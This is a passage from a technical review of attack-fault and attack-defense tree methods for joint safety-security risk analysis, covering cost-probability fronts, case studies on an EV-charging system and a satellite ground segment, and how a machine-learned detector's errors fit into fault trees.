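Checking every strategy soon becomes impossible, so Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg first turns the tree into a binary decision diagram. This is a chart of yes-or-no questions, each about whether one leaf has occurred. The answers lead to a 1 if the top event occurs and a 0 if it doesn't. The diagram merges identical parts and leaves out questions whose answers make no difference. Each leaf appears at most once on any path, so a leaf with several parents, such as a power supply that two pumps share, isn't counted twice.

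Analysts already used these diagrams for fault trees and attack trees separately. For a joint tree, the order of the questions has to follow what the attacker knows. The question about a failure comes above the question about an attack step if the attacker knows about the failure when deciding on that step, and below it otherwise. The same tree therefore gives different diagrams depending on whether the attacker can see the failures.

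Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg then treats the diagram as a Markov decision process, a model in which some moves are random and a decision-maker chooses the others. Here the answers to the questions about failures are random, while the attacker chooses the answers to the questions about attack steps and pays for each step answered "yes".

The calculation starts at the bottom and gives every node a list of options, each with a probability *p* and a cost *c*. The final 0 has the single option (0, 0), and the final 1 has (1, 0). At an attack step, the attacker can skip the step and keep the options below the "no" branch, or pay *γ~a~* on top of the cost of any option below the "yes" branch. At a failure, the program pairs every option (*p*~1~, *c*~1~) from the branch where *f* has failed with every option (*p*~0~, *c*~0~) from the branch where it hasn't:

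$$p = \pi_f\, p_1 + (1-\pi_f)\, p_0$$

$$c_{\max} = \max(c_0, c_1) \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \pi_f\, c_1 + (1-\pi_f)\, c_0$$

After processing each node, the program discards every option that another option beats. This is safe because replacing one of two combined options with a better one never makes the combination worse.

The paper's two theorems swap the weights, putting *π~f~* on the branch where *f* has not failed. The weights are correct in the paper's definition of the process and in the proof in its appendix. The swap doesn't change the result of the example, where both weights are 0.5, but a program that copied the theorems would compute a probability of 0.99 for a single failure whose actual probability is 0.01.

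For the attacker who sees both failures, with maximum cost, the calculation goes like this:

1. If neither component has failed, no attack can work, so the only useful option is (0, 0).
2. If at least one has failed, the attacker can do nothing, (0, 0), or attack a failed component, (1, 10). Attacking both would give (1, 20), which is worse.
3. One level up, the program combines the two possible outcomes for the second component. If the first component is intact, this gives (0, 0) and (0.5, 10). If the first has failed, it gives (0, 0), (0.5, 10) and (1, 10), and the program drops the middle one.
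4. At the top, it combines the outcomes for the first component. This gives (0, 0), (0.25, 10), (0.5, 10) and (0.75, 10), and only the first and last survive.

The middle options disappear because an attacker who needs a budget of 10 for one outcome can use the same budget in all the others. In general, when cost is measured as the maximum over outcomes, the best plan can depend on how the attacker reached the current state, but Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proves that the simple bottom-up calculation is still correct here.

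The calculation isn't always fast. Computing the failure probability of even an ordinary fault tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is quick for every tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that a diagram can grow exponentially with the number of attack steps, although diagrams are usually compact in practice. They also save time in attack trees by separately solving any part that connects to the rest only through its own root. For a joint tree, the lists of options can also grow if there are many different costs, each giving a slightly higher probability than the last.

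The method also works for functions that are not coherent, such as the one for the door that should be locked against burglars but open in a fire. Suppose the door is locked with probability 0.9 and a fire breaks out with probability 0.01. Without a burglar, the probability of harm is 0.009. A burglar raises it to 0.109, whether or not they can see the lock from the street. But a burglar who can see it makes the attempt only when the door is unlocked, so the expected cost is a tenth of what it is for a burglar who can't.

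### The pipeline again

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg tested the method on the oil pipeline. The decision diagram for his 50-node tree has 66 nodes, and the program solved it in 80 milliseconds. He measures cost in days of the attacker's time. Of the 2^31^ (about two billion) possible strategies, only four are on the front for maximum cost.

| Maximum cost (days) | Probability of a spill |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 |
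| 346 | 0.004 |
| 541 | 0.0538 |
| 546 | 1 |

The first row gives the probability that accidents alone cause a spill. A 346-day attack almost doubles that probability, but it works only if a particular accident also happens. In the last two rows, five more days raise the probability from about 5% to 100%. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg concludes that an attacker will usually choose the last option unless their time is strictly limited.

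When cost is measured as expected cost, the two middle options are no longer optimal. Suppose an attacker can choose among many such pipelines and spend an average of 346 days on each. Spending exactly 346 days on every pipeline gives each a 0.4% chance of a spill. Carrying out the full attack on about 63% of the pipelines and ignoring the rest takes the same total time but raises the average chance of a spill to about 64%.

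To get these results, he simplified Kumar and Stoelinga's tree, in which the order of events matters and times are exponentially distributed. He used its gates only to work out what the attacker learns before each decision. He replaced each failure rate with a fixed probability of failure within one year, and used the average duration of each attack step as its cost. For steps that someone might detect, he assumed that the attacker tries again 30 days later.

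These choices limit what the front can show. Adding up the durations is right for one person who does the steps in sequence, but a team working in parallel would finish sooner. The last two attacks take about a year and a half, but the failures have only one year to happen. The probability of 1 in the last row follows from the assumptions that every step succeeds once the attacker has paid for it and that detection only causes a delay, so the row is better read as an estimate of how long a successful attack takes. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also notes that analysts often don't know the input values exactly, and suggests methods for Markov decision processes with intervals as the next step.

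The model can represent an attack step that might fail by pairing the attacker's decision with a chance event, but each pair allows only one attempt. In a 2024 student thesis, *Modelling and Analysing Cybersecurity Risks Using Attack Fault Trees and Game Theory*, Skenderagić added repeated attempts to a simplified Gridshield tree with three receivers. Skenderagić chose the costs and probabilities without data and used PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, to find the attacker's best plan for each budget.

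| Budget | Probability without retries | Probability with retries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.354 | 0.359 |
| 75 | 0.354 (unchanged since 20) | 0.841 |
| 200 | 0.354 | 0.999 |

The first row is suspicious because an attacker can always choose not to retry, so having the option should never lower the best probability of success. The version with retries also penalizes them, which may explain the difference. The effect at large budgets is more believable, since an attempt that works 30% of the time has a 0.83 probability of working at least once in five independent tries. Locking an attacker out after the first attempt may therefore help a defender more than making each attempt somewhat harder.

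Published follow-up work has mostly addressed other problems. Milan Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's publication list on dblp, last updated in January 2026, has no second paper whose title concerns cost-probability fronts for attack-fault trees. Its 2025 entries include work on fronts that account for the defender's costs. His fronts for attack-fault trees nearly provide the measure of safety-security interaction that Kolb and colleagues found missing. Comparing a blind attacker's front with an informed attacker's shows how much knowing about failures helps the attacker. In the two-component example, this knowledge reduces the maximum cost by 10 and the expected cost by 12.5 at a probability of 0.75.

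### Cost and damage

A front of cost and probability treats every occurrence of the top event as equally bad and any attack that does not reach it as harmless. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, drop both assumptions, but only for attacks. Any node in their trees can have a damage value, and an attack's total damage is the sum over all the nodes it reaches. They give the example of thieves who try to blow open a cash machine, where the owner loses the machine even if the thieves get no money.

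Their main example is a factory. An attacker can stop production with a cyberattack, which costs 1, or by destroying the production robot, which means forcing a door (cost 2) and placing a bomb (cost 3). Forcing the door does $10,000 of damage, destroying the robot another $100,000, and stopping production $200,000. There are eight possible attacks, counting doing nothing, and four are on the front:

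| Attack | Cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 |
| Cyberattack and forced door | 3 | $210,000 |
| Forced door and bomb | 5 | $310,000 |

An analyst who looked only for the cheapest way to stop production would find the cyberattack and miss the bomb, which does over 50% more damage.

The usual bottom-up method, in which a program discards inferior options at every node, fails here. Placing the bomb costs 3 and does no damage by itself, so the program would discard it in favor of doing nothing and never find the attack that does $310,000 of damage. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga solve this by adding a third value to each option, which records whether the attack reaches the current node. The program then keeps this option, because placing the bomb reaches its node and doing nothing doesn't. If attack steps can fail, the third value is the probability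 of reaching the node.

The bottom-up calculation works only on proper trees. If a node has several parents, the calculation can count the same cost or damage twice, so the problem is instead translated into integer linear programming, for which efficient software exists. Each node gets a variable that is 1 if the attack reaches it and 0 otherwise, and the total damage is a weighted sum of these variables. The gates become inequalities. For example, an AND gate's variable cannot exceed that of any of its inputs.

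Even the simplest version of the problem is NP-complete, because it resembles packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. But the new methods are much faster than trying every attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga tested them on 500 random trees and on two systems from the literature: a data server behind a firewall and a wireless sensor that tracks wildlife in a panda reserve. The bottom-up method cut the computing time from several hours to less than a tenth of a second.

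They left open the case of trees that have both shared nodes and steps that succeed only with some probability. An analyst who wanted the Pareto front of cost and expected damage for a joint tree would often face this case, because accidental failures happen by chance and real systems have shared parts.

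## Adding defenses to the tree

Most of the trees so far leave out the defender's actions. To see what a new alarm would change, an analyst has to redraw the tree and solve it again. An attack-defense tree includes the alarm as a node that the analyst can switch on or off. Kordy, Mauw, Radomirovic and colleagues (2010) introduced these trees in *Foundations of Attack-Defense Trees*.

Each node in an attack-defense tree is a goal of either the attacker or the defender. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) defines a node as having any number of children of its own kind, joined by AND or OR, and at most one child of the other kind, its countermeasure. The countermeasure can have a countermeasure of its own, and so on. If *d* stops the attack *a*, the formula for a successful attack is *a* ∧ ¬*d*. If a further attack *e* defeats *d*, the formula becomes *a* ∧ ¬(*d* ∧ ¬*e*).

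In their example, a company stores customers' data. It requires strong passwords so that attackers cannot guess them from a dictionary, but employees then write the passwords on sticky notes or reuse them on weaker systems. The company also hires a guard to stop break-ins, but the guard carries the keys to every room, so an intruder can now steal the keys, or bribe or overpower the guard. Remotely monitored cameras counter all three attacks.

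The formula shows only whether an attack is possible. Opening three doors with the same key is as feasible as opening one, but takes longer. Kordy and colleagues therefore define several meanings for the same tree, and analysts pick the one that suits their question.

### How defenses change the cheapest attack

Here is a simplified version of the break-in, with invented costs. An intruder can force the back door (cost 5) or trick an employee into letting them in (20). The company can hire a guard (10), who stops anyone at the back door unless the intruder pays a bribe (8). It can install cameras (6), which rule out the bribe, and train its employees (15), which rules out the trick. With *b* for the back door, *g* for the guard, *r* for the bribe, *c* for the cameras, *s* for the trick and *t* for the training:

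$$f = \big(b \land \lnot(g \land \lnot(r \land \lnot c))\big) \lor (s \land \lnot t)$$

The company can choose among eight sets of defenses. Four are on the Pareto front, meaning that the company can't raise the attacker's cost further without spending more.

| Defenses | Defender's cost | Cheapest attack | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Back door | 5 |
| Guard | 10 | Back door and bribe | 13 |
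| Guard and cameras | 16 | Trick an employee | 20 |
| Guard, cameras and training | 31 | None possible | ∞ |

Cameras alone cost 6 and leave the cheapest attack at 5. A company that tested each defense separately would reject cameras, even though adding them to a guard raises the attacker's cost from 13 to 20.

Copae and colleagues (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*, compute such fronts for trees in which both sides have costs. In their money-theft example, a cover hides a keypad and a camera defeats the cover. On a proper tree, the program works from the bottom up and gives each node a list of pairs, each containing the defender's cost and the attacker's cost. In this report's earlier example, the back door has the pairs (0, 5), (10, 13) and (16, ∞), and the trick has (0, 20) and (15, ∞). At the OR gate, the program combines each pair from one list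 with each pair from the other. It adds the defender's costs, because the defender must pay for both measures, and takes the lower of the attacker's costs, because the attacker needs only one route. It then drops the inferior pairs, which leaves the four in the table.

If the tree has shared nodes, Copae and colleagues use binary decision diagrams instead. Their experiments included trees with up to 325 nodes. Adding defenses doesn't always make the calculation harder. In *Computational Aspects of Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer identified ways of interpreting the tree under which any question that can be answered efficiently on attack trees can still be answered efficiently with defenses. But a front can contain exponentially many pairs, in which case even listing them takes a long time.

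The front also assumes that the intruder knows which defenses the company has bought. An intruder who doesn't know about the guard may pay 5 for the back door and fail.

### Attacker profiles and games

*Modelling Attack-defense Trees Using Timed Automata* (Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2016) translates attack-defense trees into timed automata to include time and chance. The tree defines only what counts as success, and a separate attacker profile gives the probability that the attacker picks each available step and how long the step takes. *Quantitative Evaluation of Attack Defense Trees using Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jensen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) adds costs that grow with time. In this model, the defender chooses all the defenses at the start, and the attacker then works step by step and can retry failed steps. UPPAAL SMC, the simulator that also handles attack-fault trees, counts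 the successes.

Jensen and colleagues also vary the numbers in the profile and use statistical tests to find the values that make an attack cheapest. This search covers only attackers that those numbers can describe. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) suggests that this restriction matters. In its model, a defender tunes controls that slow both attackers and legitimate users, and the attacker can switch routes at any time. Assuming that the attacker follows a rule of thumb can do great harm to either side.

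A game needs no profile, because the program looks for the attacker's best strategy. *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2010) showed that an analyst can convert an attack-defense tree into a game in which two players take turns and one wins, or convert such a game into a tree. The conversion preserves who wins, but it covers only whether an attack can succeed and leaves out costs and probabilities.

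Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker (2016) added both in *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*. Gates that require an order divide their tree into phases. The defender moves first in each phase. The attacker sees which defenses the defender is trying, but not whether they will work, and then chooses a set of attack steps. The result is random, and both players know it when the next phase begins.

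In their example, an attacker tries to infect a computer:

1. The attacker gets a virus onto the computer by email, which works with probability 0.2, or with a USB stick, which works with probability 0.6. Trying both gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68.
2. The defender runs an anti-virus program, which misses the virus with probability 0.3.
3. The attacker runs the file, which works with probability 0.75, while the defender restores the system registry, which fails to help with probability 0.15.

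The best attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.68 × 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 0.023, compared with 0.51 if the defender does nothing. Leaving out the email lowers the probability only from 0.023 to about 0.020, and it saves the attacker 20 of the roughly 110 that the full attack costs on average.

Aslanyan and colleagues also modelled an attacker who enters a warehouse to remove the radio tags that identify its goods, as a game with 1,072 states. The best attack succeeds with probability 0.41. Their inputs imply a probability of 0.68 without any defenses. Barbed wire on the fence lowers the attacker's chance of getting onto the premises only from 0.85 to 0.82, because the attacker can throw a carpet over it, wear protective clothing or use the gate.

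These results assume that defenses are free, so the defender uses all of them. A front like Copae and colleagues' includes the defender's spending but treats every step as certain. The two approaches also differ on when the defender acts. Jensen and colleagues think it is more realistic for a defender to choose measures in advance than to actively work against an attacker. That is true of barbed wire but less true of restoring a registry, which a security team would do after noticing a virus.

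*Transformation of Attack-Defense Trees into 2-player Game Automata* (Fedorov, 2025), a thesis, presents a program that automatically converts a drawn tree, with or without shared nodes, into such a game for the model checker PRISM. The analyst can then examine one branch without rebuilding the whole tree.

### Attack-fault-defense trees

*Safety-Security Analysis via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) adds leaves for accidents, which the trees above lack. An attack-fault-defense tree has three kinds of leaf: basic failures, attack steps and basic defense steps, which are the defender's individual measures. Besides the usual gates, it has an inhibition gate with an input *A* and a trigger *B*. The output is *A* ∧ ¬*B*, so the input passes through unless the trigger is active. The trigger can be a defense that blocks an attack or a failure, or an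 attack or a failure that disables a defense.

Attacks, failures and defenses had been combined in one model before attack-fault-defense trees. The failure-attack-countermeasure graph had all three in 2015, although it came without an analysis or, as Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025) add in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, a formal meaning. André and colleagues' attack-fault trees, which do have an analysis, gained countermeasures in 2021. Soltani and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the Gridshield charging system, write that no formalism covers all three, citing Budde and colleagues (2021). The 2015 graph doesn't contradict this if a formalism has to be more than a way of drawing, but André and colleagues' trees do. The clearer contribution of attack-fault-defense trees is a definition of minimal cut sets for a system whose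 defenses can be on or off.

The definition is simple. The analyst fixes which defenses are active, and then finds the minimal cut sets of failures and attack steps as usual. Every choice of defenses has its own collection of minimal cut sets, so a tree with *n* defenses has 2^*n*^ collections. In the break-in example, let *p* be a power cut that disables the cameras. Four of the eight collections are:

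| Active defenses | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| None | {*b*}, {*s*} |
| Guard | {*b*, *r*}, {*s*} |
| Guard and cameras | {*b*, *r*, *p*}, {*s*} |
| Guard, cameras and training | {*b*, *r*, *p*} |

A defense can remove a cut set, as the training does, or add events to it, as the guard and the cameras do. The last set combines two attack steps with an accident, so neither a fault tree nor an attack-defense tree would contain it.

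### Gridshield

Gridshield, the system that reduces car charging when the grid is overloaded, relies on a sender that measures the load and radios the chargers. It is a last line of defense alongside the load management systems that charger manufacturers supply. The tree, which Soltani and colleagues drew with software and electrical engineers, has two defenses, Gridshield itself and sanity checks on the load management system's sensor readings. The table gives the number of minimal cut sets of each size for four chargers, when three receivers must fail to cause a problem.

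| Active defenses | One event | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sanity checks | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gridshield | 5 | 0 | 32 | 76 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 32 | 76 |

The total rises from 12 to 113 when Gridshield is on, because its receivers can fail in many combinations. The number of single points of failure is more informative, and it falls from 12 to 5. Gridshield itself introduces four of those five: a software bug, a human error, an attack on a sensor and misuse by an insider. With both defenses on, only the bug, the human error and the insider misuse remain single points of failure.

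The insider attack is in the tree because the designers were considering remote administration, which would let them update every unit without visiting it. Allowing only local access would have removed this single point of failure, but the designers chose remote access with extra controls and monitoring. They prioritized measures such as code reviews of the sender to deal with the other two. The tree showed the risk of remote access but has no node for easier maintenance, so the designers had to weigh that benefit themselves.

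Soltani and colleagues describe the insider attack inconsistently. In their table, it causes the top event by itself, but in their text, the load management system must also malfunction while there is too much power on the grid, so the insider attack is only one member of a larger cut set. The text may describe the real system better. If it does, the tree is missing an AND gate, and the count of single points of failure is too high.

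### A satellite ground segment

The other case comes from Ascentio, an Argentinian aerospace company that is developing a cloud service for satellite operators. The service sends commands to satellites and receives their data through shared ground stations. The top event is a failure to do this correctly and reliably. This system has many more defenses than Gridshield, including encryption, protection against denial of service, and multi-factor authentication.

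Soltani and colleagues list 22 minimal cut sets and the defenses, if any, that stop each one. Six have no effective defense, and five of those are single events, including malware, an insider attack and a human error. These are the obvious places to look for new defenses. An attack through the software supply chain, also a single event, needs two defenses at once, such as dependency scanning and another check.

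Segmentation stops ten of the 22 cut sets, more than any other defense, but this count exaggerates its value. The ten sets are all the possible pairs of five similar attack steps, so they represent a single weakness in which any two of the five steps are enough. A voting gate would show it as one item. The list also includes a set with a stolen username, a stolen password and a human error, which cannot be minimal if human error is enough by itself. The tree probably uses one abbreviation for several different human errors.

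Neither case includes measured probabilities or costs, or a comparison of its cut sets with later incidents. The cases are evidence that engineers can build such trees for real systems and find gaps in their plans, but they don't show how many gaps the engineers missed.

### Writing questions as queries

A tree with several defenses has too many collections of cut sets to read through, so an analyst needs a way to query the relevant part. In *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) propose a logic for this called AFDL. Its queries can check whether something holds in a given scenario, check whether it holds in all scenarios or at least one, or find the minimal scenarios that lead to a given event. Because few engineers want to write logical formulas, the paper also defines LangAFDL, a template language in which the analyst lists assumptions under "assume"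 and puts the question under "check" or "computeall".

For example, an engineer may want to know whether switching on Gridshield (GO) always prevents a physical overload (PO). In AFDL, this is ∀~R~(¬PO[GO ↦ 1]), where *R* ranges over all scenarios and the square brackets fix the defense as active. The template reads:

```
assume:
  set GO = 1
check:
  forall not PO
```

The same question about the tree's top event has the answer no, since single points of failure remain when Gridshield is on.

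Another of their queries requests the minimal scenarios that lead to the top event (US) and involve an attack on the physical sensor (PSA), with the sanity checks (SCI) and Gridshield both off:

```
assume:
  set PSA = 1; set SCI = 0; set GO = 0
computeall:
  MRS(US)
```

According to the cut sets in the 2026 paper, there are none. The sensor attack works by disabling Gridshield, so it adds nothing when Gridshield is already off.

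An analyst has to work out such answers by hand because the algorithms and the tool are future work. The translations also need checking, because in two of the eight printed examples the template and the formula express different questions. In one of them, multi-factor authentication is on in the formula but off in the template.

### Defenses that fail and defenses that do harm

To model a defense that fails at random, the analyst adds only a leaf and an inhibition gate, as with the power cut and the cameras. Such failures can greatly change the cost of an attack. In the table of costs, the attacker had no way in when the guard, cameras and training were all in place. If the cameras are without power 2% of the time, an intruder who comes at a random moment and pays for the back door and the bribe gets in with probability 0.02, while one who waits for a power cut is certain to get in for the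 same 13. Both cases have the same cut set, {*b*, *r*, *p*}, so to tell them apart the analyst has to specify what the intruder can see before acting, as Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method does for attack-fault trees.

A defense can also cause a hazard. For example, a door locked against burglars can trap people in a fire. An attack-fault-defense tree handles this case well because the analyst fixes the defense before looking for cut sets. The only minimal cut set is {burglar} when the door is unlocked and {fire} when it is locked. Each collection of cut sets is coherent, and comparing them shows that locking the door removes the first cut set but adds the second.

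The difficulty returns if the lock can also break and leave the door open. With the lock on, the minimal cut sets are {fire} and {burglar, broken lock}. But a fire with a broken lock does no harm, because people can get out, so the minimal cut sets again do not determine the structure function. Suppose a fire, a burglar and a broken lock are independent events with probabilities 0.01, 0.1 and 0.05. The true probability of harm is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0145, while a calculation from the cut sets gives about 0.0150. The error is small and overestimates the risk, but an analyst who relied only on the cut sets would not notice it.

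An attacker may also trigger a defense on purpose. *Safety Graph* (2026) is about safety responses that become targets in this way. It assigns each fault to a particular machine and specifies the conditions that the fault requires, adds or removes. In a mild example, someone could misuse Gridshield to switch off the chargers, which Soltani and colleagues regard as an inconvenience because it doesn't harm the grid. Their tree omits this attack because its top event is an overloaded grid. The operator of a fleet of electric ambulances would need a second tree, with uncharged vehicles as the top event and Gridshield as one of the causes.

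## What a learned component's error is in a fault tree

The leaves in the trees so far are basic failures, attack steps and defenses, and an analyst can usually tell which is which. In a tree whose top event is "the car fails to brake for a pedestrian", one of the events below might be "the detector misses the pedestrian". An accident or an attack could cause this miss, but it can also happen when every part works as designed and nobody has interfered.

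### Three causes of one error

Fault trees have always covered random hardware faults, such as a failing camera or a flipped bit in the memory that holds the model, and these faults can make a detector miss an object.

The detector can also miss the object because training left it with a weakness. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes this case in terms from SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), a car-industry approach to hazards that arise without any breakdown. The weakness is an "insufficiency" in the model, and a "triggering condition" in the input exposes it. If the training data contained few pedestrians at night, the detector may recognise them poorly, but this does no harm until a pedestrian crosses the road in the dark.

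Finally, an attacker can cause the error by altering the input, poisoning the training data or flipping bits on purpose. Each of these attacks has an accidental counterpart with the same effect on the detector:

| Effect | By accident | By attack |
|---|---|---|
| A stored number in the model changes | Radiation flips a bit | Someone induces the flip |
| Something covers part of a road sign | Mud or snow | Stickers |
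| Training examples have wrong labels | A careless annotator | Data poisoning |

Engineers who study defects often end up studying attacks too, and vice versa. *Silent Blindness* (2026) injects faults into circuits that detect malicious software, and each type of fault could come from either a defect or a deliberate attack. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) treats inaccurate labels as an especially critical concern for the track detector of a driverless train, and an attacker could also introduce such labels.

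But the columns differ in which inputs the damage affects. Suppose a training set has 100,000 images, 2,000 of which show stop signs, and 1,000 of the labels are wrong. Careless annotators would mislabel about 20 of the stop signs. An attacker who could change 1,000 labels might change only stop sign labels, and so mislabel half of the stop signs.

The road sign shows that the three causes are not simply three inputs to an OR gate. Neither mud nor stickers would matter if the model recognised partly covered signs, so the weakness is a necessary part of both the accident and the attack. Let *r* be a harmful bit flip from radiation and *i* one that an intruder induces. Let *l* be mistaken labels and *p* poisoned ones, either of which leaves the model weak at recognising covered signs. With *m* for mud and *s* for stickers, the detector misses the sign if

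$$f = r \lor i \lor \big((l \lor p) \land (m \lor s)\big)$$

This has six minimal cut sets. Two contain only accidents, {*r*} and {*l*, *m*}, and two contain only attack steps, {*i*} and {*p*, *s*}. In {*l*, *s*}, an attacker exploits a weakness that an honest mistake left behind, and in {*p*, *m*}, an attacker plants a weakness and leaves the weather to trigger it. (The formula assumes that the same weakness makes the model vulnerable to mud and to stickers. If not, each trigger needs its own.)

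### Leaf or intermediate event?

In the example, the detector's error is an intermediate event and only its causes are leaves. The main reason for this rule is that a single leaf called "the detector misses the sign" would hide all six cut sets. That leaf would also be both a basic failure and an attack step, so it would need both a probability and a cost. Finally, the causes have different remedies. For example, error-correcting memory protects against flipped bits but not against mud.

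The rule also brings out shared causes, such as fog that can blind two detectors. Two leaves for the detectors' errors would look independent.

Nobody can list all the weaknesses of a trained model. In the 2023 presentation *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller points out that examples replace a complete specification, and that engineers can hardly divide such a model into blocks whose functions they understand. A fault tree that contains only known causes therefore leaves out the errors that nobody can explain. A test on real images counts those errors too, so it can provide a number for the model's error as a whole. Fault tree analysts have traditionally stopped dividing events at the level where they can justify a number.

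The leaves may also depend on one another. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, draw a fault tree for an invented but realistic pair of sensors in a self-driving car. Its leaves are triggering conditions, such as dense traffic and hidden objects, that activate the sensors' insufficiencies. The usual calculation treats these leaves as independent, but objects are hidden more often in dense traffic. Gansch and colleagues prefer a causal Bayesian network, which can represent this dependence.

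A joint tree needs the rule anyway, because without it the attack steps have nowhere to attach. The objection about unknown weaknesses is a good reason to add one more leaf, for errors in ordinary conditions that no other leaf covers. This leaf's probability is the error rate in testing minus the part due to the named causes.

Zeller's component fault and deficiency trees add mitigation measures and deficiencies to component fault trees. A deficiency is a single leaf that represents both a weakness and the condition that triggers it. Zeller tried the method on a small rover that measures distances with ultrasonic sensors and detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. The cut sets could combine broken parts with deficiencies, and so showed where a mitigation was missing.

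The case study produced no probabilities. Zeller writes that there is "no approach for quantification of deficiencies available yet" and suggests that Bayesian networks might provide one. He also asks whether the weakness and the condition that triggers it should sometimes be separate elements. They should be separate in a tree with attackers, because in {*l*, *s*} the weakness is an accident and the trigger is an attack step.

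### Why an error rate is not a failure rate

A pump's failure rate describes breakdowns that happen at random and last until someone repairs them. By contrast, a trained model that is no longer being trained and runs on healthy hardware is normally deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same image. It does not wear out, and restarting it does not correct its errors.

The apparent randomness comes from the inputs. If *c* ranges over the conditions in which the detector might work, then

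$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{error} \mid c)$$

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a model's failure probability in this way, with each possible input as its own condition. The second factor is then 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. With broader conditions such as "rain", it is the share of rainy images that the model gets wrong. Here is an example with invented numbers:

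| Condition | How often it occurs | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Rain | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| Low sun | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.0040 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.0057 |

The detector misses 0.57% of pedestrians overall but 20% in low sun, a rate 35 times as high. An attacker who wants a crash and can choose the time will wait for low sun. That choice changes only *P*(*c*), the probability of each condition, and leaves the model and its miss rate in each condition the same.

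An attacker can also create a condition that almost never occurs naturally, such as a sticker with a pattern designed to fool the model. Even if the detector fails every time it sees the sticker, this adds nothing to the 0.57%, because the test images contain no such stickers. Testing on more ordinary images would not reveal the problem. (*P*(*c*) can also change innocently, for example when the manufacturer starts selling the car in a country with longer winters.)

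Adding a second copy of the detector doesn't help, just as adding a second identical channel didn't help against a shared exploit. Both copies receive the same image and make the same mistake, so the probability that both miss the pedestrian is still 0.0057. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as a lidar, helps only to the extent that it fails in different conditions.

### A budget for missed signs

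Pai makes the most detailed attempt to include a learned component's error in a quantitative fault tree. The example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera films the way ahead, and a neural network detects No Entry signs so that the system can warn the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning. The pilot is still the main protection, so a faulty warning counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows a probability of up to 0.001 per flight hour.

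The tree's top event is a malfunction of the warning. The events below it are malfunctions of the cockpit display and of the braking controller, other random hardware failures, and the learned component's failure to detect signs correctly. Pai makes this last event a leaf. Such trees conventionally include hardware failures but not software errors, and Pai justifies the exception with the definition of failure probability above.

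The calculation runs from the budget down to the network:

1. The learned component may miss a sign with a probability of at most 0.0002 per taxi operation. Pai takes this figure from an earlier analysis of the same system.
2. The component looks at 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.
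3. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{12-k}$$

4. This stays within the budget as long as *p* is at most about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00005.

So a network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten would be good enough. Pai also calculates that about 26,400 independent test images are enough to measure the miss rate to within 0.012, with a 0.1% chance of a larger error.

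The low failure probability depends on the assumption that the images are independent, but they are not, because they show the same sign from the same aircraft a fraction of a second apart. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next, and the network has no memory, so it can't use earlier images. In the extreme case, where the network misses a sign in either all 12 images or none, the probability of failure is 0.1, which is 500 times the budget.

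A much weaker dependence is enough to exceed the budget. Suppose the network misses 60% of images in the 1% of approaches with low sun and about 9.5% in the rest, and that images within one approach are otherwise independent. The average miss rate is still 10%, so the network meets Pai's requirement for single images. But the component fails in about two thirds of the approaches with low sun, which makes the overall probability of failure about 0.0067, or 33 times the budget.

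Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements and that engineers must verify them on realistic sequences, in which the images do depend on one another. That is a fair answer, because one of the requirements is the 0.0002 itself, and a test of whole approaches would reveal the problem with low sun. But to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.0002, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

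His other argument is weaker. He writes that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so requirements derived from them are the "tolerable worst-case". But a network that fails consistently in low sun is worse than one that makes the same number of errors at random, even though it is far from failing all the time.

The budget also has no room for an attacker. Pai assumes that the camera works, that the data arrive uncorrupted and that nothing adversarial enters the images during pre-processing, and he leaves robustness to future work. He proposes to divide the permitted error into a part for abnormal inputs and a part for everything else, with the first part based on how often abnormal inputs occur. This would work for snow. For stickers it requires the frequency of attacks, which is the number that analysts have most trouble estimating. (Attack trees for evasion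 attacks start from the attacker's options instead.)

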